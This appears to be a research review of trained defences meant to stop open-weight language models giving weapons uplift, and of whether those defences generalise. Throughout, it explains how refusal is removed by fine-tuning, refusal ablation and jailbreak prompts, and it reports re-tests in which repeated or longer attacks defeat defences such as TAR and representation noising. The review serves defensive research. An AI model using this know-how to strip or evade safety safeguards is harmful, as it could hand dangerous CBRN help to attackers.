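# Fine-tuning defences against the elicitation of harmful capabilities, and whether they generalise across models

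## How harmful capabilities are elicited and what a defence can try to prevent

A fine-tuning defence is further training that a developer gives a language model to make it harder for people to get dangerous help from it, mostly help with building weapons. Large language models have learned enough chemistry and biology to be of some use to someone who wants to build a weapon, so developers train them to refuse such requests. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, refusal is one of several safeguards. An open-weight model, whose parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and change, often has few others, and whoever holds the weights can usually remove the refusal behaviour. Researchers have proposed many defences against this, but they disagree about whether any of them works and whether success on one model is a reason to expect success on another.

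### Uplift

Specialists group the hazards as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE), though many leave out explosives and write CBRN. They worry about uplift, which is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary sources. A model that repeats an encyclopaedia entry gives no uplift, even if the entry is alarming. An uplift study compares how well people do with a model against how well others do with only ordinary sources, such as the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that treaties and national security law make the real task hard to study, so researchers often substitute a harmless one that calls for similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

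The results so far are mixed. According to the same report, early studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Models appear even stronger on tests of knowledge. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Some experts argue that knowledge is only part of the difficulty, because a novice must also get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand.

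Larger studies have begun to appear. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without subject expertise wrote attack plans across the four CBRN domains, and 67 experts judged the plans against criteria that the researchers had fixed before collecting any data. The developer then added training data aimed at the kinds of help the study had found. The study assessed written plans but not laboratory work, so it measured only part of what people mean by uplift.

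Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons-related capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year. Much of this protection consists of filters on models' inputs and outputs. These filters are separate from the model's weights, so a person who downloads a model can run it without them.

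### Why refusal can go while the knowledge stays

A language model acquires its knowledge and its habits of response at different stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it most of what it can say about a subject such as chemistry. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reward better answers over worse ones. The good answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, and after enough such examples the model's most likely response is to decline. This training does not require removing the model's knowledge of chemistry, and developers would not want to remove it, because students and pharmacists need the same knowledge. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes the converse point that a model cannot generate information that was absent from pre-training unless someone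 supplies it later, in further training or in the prompt.

Research on the insides of models fits this account. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany a particular behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends on a single such pattern, called a direction, and that models answer once it is removed. Later work found that refusal in newer models takes up several dimensions and partly splits by category of harm, and that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that removing refusal leaves the content of the answers in place, for an attacker to use or a defender to alter.

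More direct evidence comes from *TAMPERBENCH*, in which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. On every model, at least one attack made harmful answers far more common while lowering the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. That test does not specifically measure weapons knowledge, but it would be surprising if an attack damaged only that.

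### Three routes, and who can take them

Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it would otherwise withhold. The main routes are prompting, fine-tuning and refusal ablation, which differ in the access the attacker needs.

Prompting changes the wording of the request and leaves the model as it is, so anyone who can type to the model can try it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, noted that training had made models more resistant during 2025, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. As of August 2026, several frontier models did not meet the minimal standard that FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets for safeguards against widely accessible jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusal) in CBRNE and hacking. A company that hosts a model can watch for such prompts, close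 the account and fix the weakness, but nobody monitors a person who runs the weights at home, and that person can make as many attempts as they like.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights. Hossain and colleagues point out that a few harmful examples can suppress refusal, and that harmless data can also weaken it by accident when a developer adapts a model to an ordinary purpose. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without permission. A customer of a hosted model can do so only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. The provider can then screen the data, but researchers have built data sets that pass the screening and still weaken refusal.

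Some customers are losing access to fine-tuning services. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has barred organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning from creating jobs, and existing customers will lose the ability on 6 January 2027. Microsoft has kept fine-tuning available to current customers of two older OpenAI models, as it announced in the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

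Refusal ablation, also called abliteration, removes refusal by editing a model's weights directly, without further training. Only someone who has the weights can make this edit, but people share the edited models. Russinovich reports that versions with refusal removed appear in public within days of the release of essentially every popular open-weight model, so a person with bad intentions need not make the edit themselves. The term "tampering" covers refusal ablation, fine-tuning that weakens safeguards, and interference with a model's activations while it runs.

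Customers of a hosted model can prompt it and sometimes fine-tune it, and the provider can monitor both. Someone who has the weights can use any elicitation method and combine several.

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best of them on 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. This figure rests on an index of general ability, and the lag may be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. Neither number measures CBRNE capability. But both lags are shorter than the time since 2025, when closed developers first decided that they could not rule out weapons help from their own systems. Models that surpass those systems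 in general ability are now free to download, and they cannot be recalled.

### What a defence can aim at

A "fine-tuning defence", in the broad sense, is any defence trained into a model, whether it is meant to block prompting, fine-tuning or refusal ablation. Only some of these defences are meant to block fine-tuning itself.

Trained defences are one of several kinds of safeguard. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists filtering of pre-training data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluation before deployment. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer rely on monitoring or access control. Hossain and colleagues make a similar distinction among defences against tampering. Some act while a customer fine-tunes the model and others repair it afterwards, but both need a provider who controls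 the process, so only defences added before release are still in place when someone downloads the weights.

The most obvious aim for such a defence is to make the model keep refusing. Designers try to spread refusal more widely through the model, or simulate its removal during training so that the model learns to refuse anyway. If this works, the model still refuses after the attack.

Another aim is to make harmful retraining take very long or ruin the model, even if the attacker can train it as much as they like. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning into two strategies, anchoring and self-destruction. Roughly, anchoring tries to hold the model's safe behaviour steady under further training, while self-destruction ties harmful ability to useful ability so that an attacker cannot train the first without damaging the second. Anchoring refusal overlaps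 with the aim of keeping refusal in place, but the aim of hindering retraining is distinct in that it can succeed by degrees. Success also depends on the attacker's alternatives, since making one model much harder to retrain achieves little if the attacker can download an equally capable undefended model.

A defence can also try to remove hazardous knowledge, so that a model that stops refusing still cannot provide it. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the pre-training data or try to remove the knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. Strictly speaking, only unlearning is a fine-tuning defence, because filtering happens before the model is trained. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that fine-tuning can often undo post-training protections with little computing power, whereas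 undoing a strict filter often takes significantly more. The institute tested filtering on protein models and found it effective and selective, though not necessarily durable. Removing knowledge can also make a model less useful for medical research, because some of what would help a weapon-maker also helps medical researchers.

The remaining aim is to spoil the answers. The designer accepts that an attacker will remove the model's refusal, and trains the model to give fluent but deliberately wrong decoy answers once that happens. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders have long planted fake files and systems for intruders to find. The decoy answers should appear only in the model's attacked state, after someone has removed its refusal. In its clean state, as released, the model should behave just like the original, so Russinovich's defence by design does nothing against a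 clever prompt to the released model.

These aims need different metrics. A common one, the StrongREJECT score, rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing an answer to a harmful request is. It suits defences that try to preserve refusal, but not those that produce decoys, because a good decoy is also specific and convincing and should score about as high as real help. For decoys, researchers report the fatal-flaw rate, which is the share of answers in which a judge finds an error that makes the procedure fail as written.

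A fatal-flaw rate is meaningful only when compared with that of an undefended control (the original model after the same attack), because models make mistakes even without a defence. A harmfulness score can also mislead, because a tampered model can score as very harmful while being too damaged to help anybody. Hossain and colleagues saw this when they dropped their limit on lost ability, so they count tampering as successful only if the model's general capabilities largely survive. Tamper resistance likewise requires both that the safeguard survives the tampering and that the model stays useful.

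### Four senses of "generalise"

A defence that works in a published experiment can generalise in at least four senses, and it may succeed in one but not another.

A training recipe tuned on one model may or may not work on others. Model families differ in architecture, size and post-training, and the recipe may depend on some peculiarity of the model it was tuned on. The number of models in a study therefore matters less than how the researchers chose them. Russinovich's eight models come from five families and include one released after the training recipe and test set were frozen. That model provides a fairer test than the others because nobody could have adjusted the method to suit it.

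A defence that holds against one attack may or may not hold against others. The other attack might take a different route, such as fine-tuning instead of refusal ablation, or it might be a variation on the same route, possibly designed with knowledge of the defence. It might also be the same attack with more training. *A Few Steps Further* points out that the attacker chooses the amount of training after release, so resistance to a short attack is no evidence of resistance to a long one.

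The CBRNE hazards involve very different bodies of knowledge, and researchers have not studied them equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that chemical risk has had less attention than biological risk, and the decoy experiments in *Fool's Gold* cover only those two. Researchers routinely test models on held-out prompts, meaning requests they did not use in training. Good results show that the model learned more than a list of questions, but they do not show how it would respond to a hazard that was absent from the training data.

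Finally, a defence may fail against attackers who have more information. Decoy answers depend almost entirely on what the attacker knows. Russinovich distinguishes between attackers who cannot verify anything, those who can check a proposed answer, and those with an outside source of correct answers, such as another model. Attackers with full independent knowledge are excluded from the defence's main claim. Russinovich also accepts that the defence is void if the developer has already published the undefended original, because an attacker can compare the two versions or use the old one. The defence is meant for first releases, so it does not cover open-weight models already in circulation.

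## The view that refusal can be trained to survive tampering

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing as its developer leaves it, but not for refusing after someone has changed its weights. Some researchers think developers can fill this gap in the training. They propose attacking the model during development, or otherwise preparing it for attack, and training it until the attack stops working.

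### What an immunised model must do

Domenic Rosati and colleagues defined this aim in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They argued that a model whose safeguards are easily removed is unsafe however well it behaves on release. They call a model "immunised" if it has resistance, stability and generalisation, and preferably trainability. They assume an attacker who has the weights and enough harmful examples to train on, but lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, such as an automatic classifier's score for the model's answers, and sets a threshold φ for the highest acceptable score.

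Resistance concerns how that score changes during an attack. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the weights slightly to fit a small batch of examples. If f(t) is the model's harmfulness after t steps, strong resistance means f(t) ≤ φ for every t, so the attacker fails even with an unlimited budget. Weak resistance means only that the attacker needs many steps to pass φ, ideally more than they can pay for. Rosati's group suggested cryptographic locks on the weights to achieve strong resistance, but most trained defences are designed for weak resistance.

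Stability requires the immunised model to do harmless tasks about as well as the original. Without this condition, overwriting a model with noise would count as a defence. The immunised model should also be no easier to jailbreak than the original.

The generalisation condition exists because the defender will not have the attacker's data. In-domain generalisation means the defence holds when the attacker trains on different examples of the same kind of harm. Cross-domain generalisation means it also holds for another kind of harm, for example when the defender prepared the model against training on toxic writing but the attacker trains it to answer harmful questions.

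Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about as many steps as before. Rosati's group made this condition optional, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. But ordinary users who wanted to retrain such a model would have an innocent reason to break the protection.

Whether a defence succeeds depends on where the defender sets the threshold φ. The strict choice is the original model's harmfulness before any attack, so a defended model must be as safe after tampering as an ordinary one is on release. The lenient choice requires only that the defended model be less harmful than the undefended control after the same attack. Rosati's group accepted the lenient choice as an early research goal for difficult data, but did not think a method that met only this standard should count as a defence. Researchers usually report the improvement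 over the control, so their results look better than they would against the strict threshold.

### Disrupting the activations behind harmful answers

Ordinary safety training often leaves harmful abilities intact beneath what the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a thin "wrapper". Several methods from 2024 instead work on the activations from which a model produces a harmful answer.

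Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make the change go deeper. They assumed an attacker who fine-tunes the released weights on harmful examples while the defender can no longer intervene. Training always works by lowering a "loss", a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants. Here the loss has three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

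ℓ_stability is the model's error in predicting harmless text, and keeping it low preserves ordinary ability. ℓ_ascent is the model's error in predicting harmful text, which training increases because the term is subtracted. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, and lowering it removes structure that an attacker's training could otherwise build on. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

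When the researchers left out the noise term, the defence mainly changed the model's last layers, and strong attacks brought the harmful answers back. The protection also vanished when they ran the full method with the earliest layers frozen. Both results support their claim that a defence has to change layers throughout the network.

The main test used Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories such as violent crime. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. The defended model ended between 0.08 and 0.13, a little above the strict threshold. Extra training on refusals gave no protection.

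The defence had little effect on the model's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, went from 0.46 to 0.45, and it learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original model did. The defence also held when the attack used categories of harm left out of the defence training, but it did not hold across domains. Rosati and colleagues reported that an attacker could break it by using a different collection of harmful questions or by searching more thoroughly for a strong attack.

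*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different attacker, who writes hostile prompts or interferes with activations but does not retrain the model. On harmful text, the training penalises activations that point in a similar direction to the original model's, and the penalty reaches zero when the two are at right angles. On harmless text, it penalises any distance between them. A model that begins a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it, because the activations that used to produce such answers no longer arise.

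A model with good refusal training seldom produces those activations, so the researchers deleted the harmful requests from their training examples and kept only the harmful answers.

They tested two models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. The defence reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B, with almost no change in general ability. In every condition, the defended models gave fewer harmful answers than the original models did without an attack. These results would comfortably meet the strict threshold, but the test did not include fine-tuning.

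Latent adversarial training, as described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), treats a model as two functions: f turns text into activations, and g turns activations into a prediction of the next words. At each training step, an automatic adversary searches for a disturbance δ to the activations, below a fixed size, that pushes the model towards a harmful answer. The model then learns to give the harmless answer y to the request x despite the disturbance, by lowering the loss on g(f(x) + δ). The method does not assume a particular kind of attack, because δ represents anything that could push the activations towards a harmful answer.

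Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, later tested a Llama-3-8B model trained like this. An automated search for hostile prompts succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the original model, and the MMLU score fell by about two points. Refusal ablation still succeeded 45.0% of the time, not much less than the original's 53.3%.

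### Simulating the fine-tuning attack

None of these methods trains the model against an actual fine-tuning attack. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) trained against such attacks with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assumed an attacker who can fine-tune the weights in any way but will not spend a significant fraction of the original pre-training cost, because for that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards. They excluded hostile prompts from the threat model.

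TAR starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. To restrict hazardous knowledge, for example, the researchers first trained the model to map hazardous text to random activations. They then repeated the following cycle, 750 times in the knowledge experiments:

1. In an inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps. The attack comes from a small set that varies the data and the strength of the training.
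2. The trainer tests the attacked model on hazardous text that the attacker did not use, and calculates a "tamper-resistance loss", which is high if the attack worked.
3. The trainer works out which change to the weights would lower that loss, and applies it to the model as it was before the attack.
4. The same update includes a "retain loss", which keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

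In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks and the two λs set how much each aim counts. An exact calculation would have to trace how every weight affected every step of the attack, which is too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

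The choice of tamper-resistance loss was critical. An older approach was to maximise the attacker's prediction error, but the model learned to make that error enormous in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. TAR instead aims to keep the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word of hazardous text (high entropy). By the end of training, this held the attacker back through all 64 steps.

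Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to weapons work, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. Guessing scores 25%. They attacked the biology version in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each, and ran each 500-step attack three times. The table gives their reported accuracy in per cent.

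| Hazard | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | TAR after the most successful attack | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 68 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 38 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 36 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

Earlier methods did much worse. After the same attacks, the best of them averaged 61.3% in biology, 44.3% in chemistry and 41.3% in cybersecurity, so attackers had recovered most of the knowledge. These were the first results to suggest that a safeguard in an open-weight language model could withstand hundreds of steps of hostile training.

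However, the averages make the defence look stronger in biology than it is, because a real attacker can try several attacks and keep the one that works. Four of the 26 attacks brought the biology score back to 60% or more. The defence was more robust in chemistry and cybersecurity, where even the most successful attack recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Developers can reduce this loss by putting less weight on tamper resistance. With that setting, the biology version lost about five points of general knowledge, but its average hazardous-knowledge score after attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, as training on economics raised accuracy in that subject by about five points and restored little hazardous biology knowledge.

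Failed attacks left the model poor at ordinary questions too. The researchers considered this the attacker's problem, but acknowledged that an innocent user could have the same problem if their training data happened to contain hazardous material.

TAR did much less for refusal. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same model to keep refusing after an attack, then fine-tuned it in five ways. Harmful requests then succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Meeting the strict threshold would have required a rate no higher than 14.7%, the ordinary model's rate before any tampering. The defended model also scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. The strong evidence for TAR therefore concerns hazardous knowledge that a model no longer shows and an attacker cannot easily restore, and does not extend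 to refusal.

Simulating real fine-tuning is slow, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the computing cost for larger models as a limitation. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, looked for a cheaper opponent. They wrote down the ideal problem as finding weights that do the least harm after the worst possible attack:

minimise over θ the maximum over A of L_harm(A(θ)), subject to L_cap(θ) ≤ ε

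Here A is any attack, L_harm measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to safe ones, and L_cap measures lost ability, which may not exceed a small ε. Nobody can solve this problem directly, because each update to the model would require a search for the best possible attack on it.

AntiDote replaces that search with a second neural network, the adversary. When the model processes a harmful request, the adversary takes the model's activations as input and produces a compact set of changes to the model's weights. Training alternates between the two networks, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The adversary learns to produce changes that make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the model learns to prefer the safe answer with those changes in place.

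The trainer then removes those changes and teaches ordinary skills to the clean model, partly by penalising departures from the original model's predictions. Sanyal and colleagues credit this separation for the small loss of ability, which they put at under 0.5%. In TAR's cycle, a single update has to achieve both aims.

The AntiDote researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and no fixed budget or method. They tested ten models from six developers, ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on one part harmful data to four parts harmless, the ordinary version of Google's Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers 44.2% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the AntiDote version. For the smallest model, the rate fell from 31.5% to 5.1%. The researchers also ran 52 other attacks, including hostile prompts, interference with activations and direct changes to the weights,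 and the defended model did well against most of them. It did slightly worse than rival methods when an attacker hid the harmful request among harmless material, apparently because the activations then looked normal.

This is a much wider range of models than in the TAR experiments, but the main attack was fairly mild. Even the undefended models gave unsafe answers less than half the time after the attack, so the test provides little evidence about how the defence would perform against the unlimited attacker whom Sanyal and colleagues had in mind. An existing defence called Booster performed almost as well on several models and marginally better on one. The training data covered harm in general and did not focus on CBRNE.

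### Simulating refusal ablation

Yu and colleagues based their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), on the refusal direction that Arditi's group had identified. They examined four kinds of jailbreak prompt and found that all of them moved the activations away from this direction. When they restored the direction, the prompts mostly stopped working. Removing the direction therefore imitates many attacks at once with little computation.

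ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the activations during part of the training on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to recognise harm from other signs. On harmless requests, it leaves the activations unchanged and trains the model to answer helpfully. Because the model changes during training, ReFAT recalculates the direction every few steps.

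The researchers tested three models on 400 harmful requests. Before ReFAT, refusal ablation succeeded 53.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 85.6% on Mistral-7B and 92.8% on Gemma-7B. After ReFAT, these rates fell to 10.4%, 21.1% and 18.8%. MMLU scores changed by less than one point. After ordinary refusal training on the same data, ablation still succeeded between 44% and 70% of the time.

All three models met the strict threshold. Under ablation, they gave harmful answers no more often than the originals did without any attack, although two of those originals were already rather unsafe. The test used the same kind of ablation as the training, which makes it easier than a test with a new attack. Yu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and they found some prompts still elicited harmful answers, often ones that led the model to use another language or slang.

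Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART) applies the idea to the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, noticed that existing defences do not constrain how a model behaves after refusal ablation, and ART adds such a constraint. In each cycle, an inner loop ablates the model using the edit that most increases the likelihood of harmful text. The trainer then adjusts the original weights to make harmful text less likely in the ablated version, while also training the unablated version to refuse.

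ART cut the success rate of refusal ablation from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3-1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. These figures look much worse than ReFAT's, but the test was harder because Kuo and colleagues tried many variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. Even so, 49% is far above the 6% of harmful requests that the original Gemma model answered before the attack. ART also raised that model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

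ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time on the Llama model with or without it. TAR had the opposite weakness, reducing fine-tuning's success to 50.4% while ablation still succeeded 83% of the time. When the researchers trained a model with both, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and ablation 67%. The two defences can therefore be combined without cancelling each other out. But Kuo and colleagues say that no defence they tested made an attacked model as safe as an unattacked one.

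### Why resistance might extend to unseen attacks

No developer can simulate every attack, so the case for this kind of training depends on whether it also protects against attacks that were not simulated. It might, because different attacks may work through the same mechanism. Zou and colleagues argue that although there are endless ways to ask for a harmful answer, the model has to pass through the same internal states to write it, so a defence that disrupts those states need not be tailored to the prompt. ReFAT provides some support for this. Its training simulated only the removal of one direction, yet it also protected against kinds of prompt that the model had not seen in training. On Mistral-7B, for instance, it cut the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 63.5% to 16.6%, and of another from 69.7% to 21.8%.

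The other reason is that a model may learn general resistance from varied simulated attacks, much as it learns a general skill from varied examples. TAR provides the best evidence for this. Its simulated attacks lasted at most 64 steps, but the resistance usually held for 500. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps made the protection last longer, which suggests that developers can increase resistance by using more computing power. In one run the protection lasted for 1,000 steps, though beyond 500 it varied between repeats. Changing the data did not help the attacker much either. Fine-tuning on hazardous biology texts that TAR had never used left the model no better than guessing.

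Early versions of TAR failed against one type of attack, so the researchers added a short version of it to the attacks simulated in training. The average biology score after attack fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Only two of the 26 test attacks were of the added type, and they account for less than a quarter of that fall, so most of the benefit must have come from better resistance to the other attacks.

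But the researchers already knew some of the test attacks, having added them after finding that they broke earlier versions. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns attacks that resemble the simulated ones but use more steps or different data. Results are weaker when the attacker uses a different kind of attack. ART did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR reduced the success of refusal ablation only from 99% to 83%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model with circuit breakers, which had resisted hostile prompts well, answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning than the ordinary model did.

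Supporters can reply that the simulations should then include every known attack, and that TAR has shown how adding an attack can repair a weakness. AntiDote also has the adversary search for new weaknesses as the model improves. With either method, the developer has to find the weakness before release.

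## The view that reported resistance does not last

Most of the evidence for tamper resistance comes from tests in which the researchers who designed a defence also chose the attacks. Sceptics accept that those attacks failed, but doubt that this is good evidence that untried attacks would fail too.

A claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning covers any data, settings and length of training an attacker might choose, but a test covers only a few of those combinations. Because the attacker needs only one that works, the relevant measure is the highest harmfulness that any of these attacks can produce, and a limited test is likely to underestimate it.

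Reported resistance can also be due to chance. The result of fine-tuning depends partly on random factors, such as the order of the training examples, so the same attack can fail once and work the next time. If one run succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A researcher who runs an attack with a 30% success rate only once will probably report that the defence held, but five runs would produce at least one success 83% of the time.

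Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that defences hold up better in their designers' tests than in other researchers' tests. Designers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the defences, the best resistance that Casper's group knows of lasts several hundred training steps. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because one step usually uses several examples.

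### Two defences re-tested

The best-known case studies are by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-tested representation noising and the biology version of TAR because the designers of both had stated clearly what the defences should withstand and what would count as failure. They attacked the models the designers had released, mostly with the kinds of attack the designers claimed their defences could resist. Several ordinary changes to the evaluation were enough to change whether the defences appeared to work.

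One way Qi's group tested the defences was to repeat the attacks. The original code for representation noising always presented the training examples in the same order. The group shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings they tried, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended control. The published results were genuine but at the favourable end of a wide range. TAR's designers had reported that two particular attacks failed completely and that a third brought the hazardous biology score back to about 45%. Over five runs of each attack, the most successful run raised the score above 60%, not far below the undefended model's.

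Qi's group also replaced the designers' training code with a standard, widely used program. The attacks generally became more reliable, and representation noising no longer gave any clear benefit. For TAR, a small change to the settings made one erratic attack succeed consistently. The researchers also found that about 75% of the questions in the original representation noising test appeared in the data used to train the defence and carry out the attack, so the test mostly did not use held-out prompts.

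The first TAR model released did no better than guessing on hazardous biology questions in the standard test, which presents each question in a bare format and checks which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. Without attacking the model, Qi's group put the same questions in its normal chat format and read its written answers, and it scored over 45%. A later release of TAR did not have this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

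The last change was to train the models on unrelated, harmless data. Training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour that representation noising had suppressed, and training on harmless text restored much of the TAR model's score on hazardous biology. Such training should not bring back knowledge that a model has really lost. Qi and colleagues therefore advise caution about calling these methods "unlearning", since the information may still be in the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns that as few as ten unrelated examples have broken leading unlearning methods.

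Qi's group also objected to how TAR's designers summarised their results. The main figure was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of the same approach on the same data. The designers themselves had found that a very common form of fine-tuning, which needs less compute, largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 attacks used it, so it hardly affected the average.

For these reasons the researchers recommend narrower claims. They compare defences to safes, some of which are rated to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe is burglar-proof. Designers of a defence should likewise specify the attacks it is meant to withstand, test it with attacks built to defeat it, repeat those attacks and report the worst result. If they cannot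 test that widely, they should claim less. A defence that only stops users from accidentally weakening a model would still be progress, provided its designers describe it that way.

Qi's group examined the 2024 version of the TAR paper, which claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues make more cautious claims in the 2025 version. Qi's group also found that TAR still made some attacks fail or work less reliably. Their case studies cover only two defences, each on one model, so they cannot establish that other defences would fail too.

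### Continuing the attack

In October 2026, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues published a broader test, *A Few Steps Further*, which surveyed fifteen defences and tested six of them. (A version from May, titled *One Step to the Side*, makes a different argument, so its findings are not interchangeable with these.) They argue that every defence in the survey protects the model against a limited representation of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack. None of these protections is enforced after release, so an attacker who keeps training may move the model beyond the region where they work.

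The researchers applied the six defences to four models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They attacked each defended model at three intensities of training, for a total of 72 defended runs, and attacked the undefended controls in the same way. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples, repeated three times. At 21 points during the attack, they measured the model's average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 held-out prompts and its accuracy on 600 general questions.

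All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, and in most runs it began to rise within the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended models. On Llama-3.1, at the highest training intensity, the six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended control, with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

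Attacks did not always reduce the model's general ability. Vaccine is a defence that trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its activations. When Llama-2 with this defence came under attack, its harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on general questions rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

One defence held out on one model. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) gives extra training weight to the safety examples a model is most likely to forget. On Zephyr, the defended model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any attack intensity. But the defended model was much weaker even before any attack, with a general score of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Its score fell to 0.378 at the highest intensity. This loss of general ability would fail the stability condition for immunisation. The researchers say they cannot tell whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

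In other cases the attack made the model more harmful but also damaged it. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 at the highest intensity and then fell back to 0.241, while the general score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A model in that condition might be of little use to an attacker. The damage was milder on Zephyr with CTRAP, a defence meant to make a model collapse under harmful training. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and the general score fell from 0.574 to 0.501, so the model kept most of its general ability.

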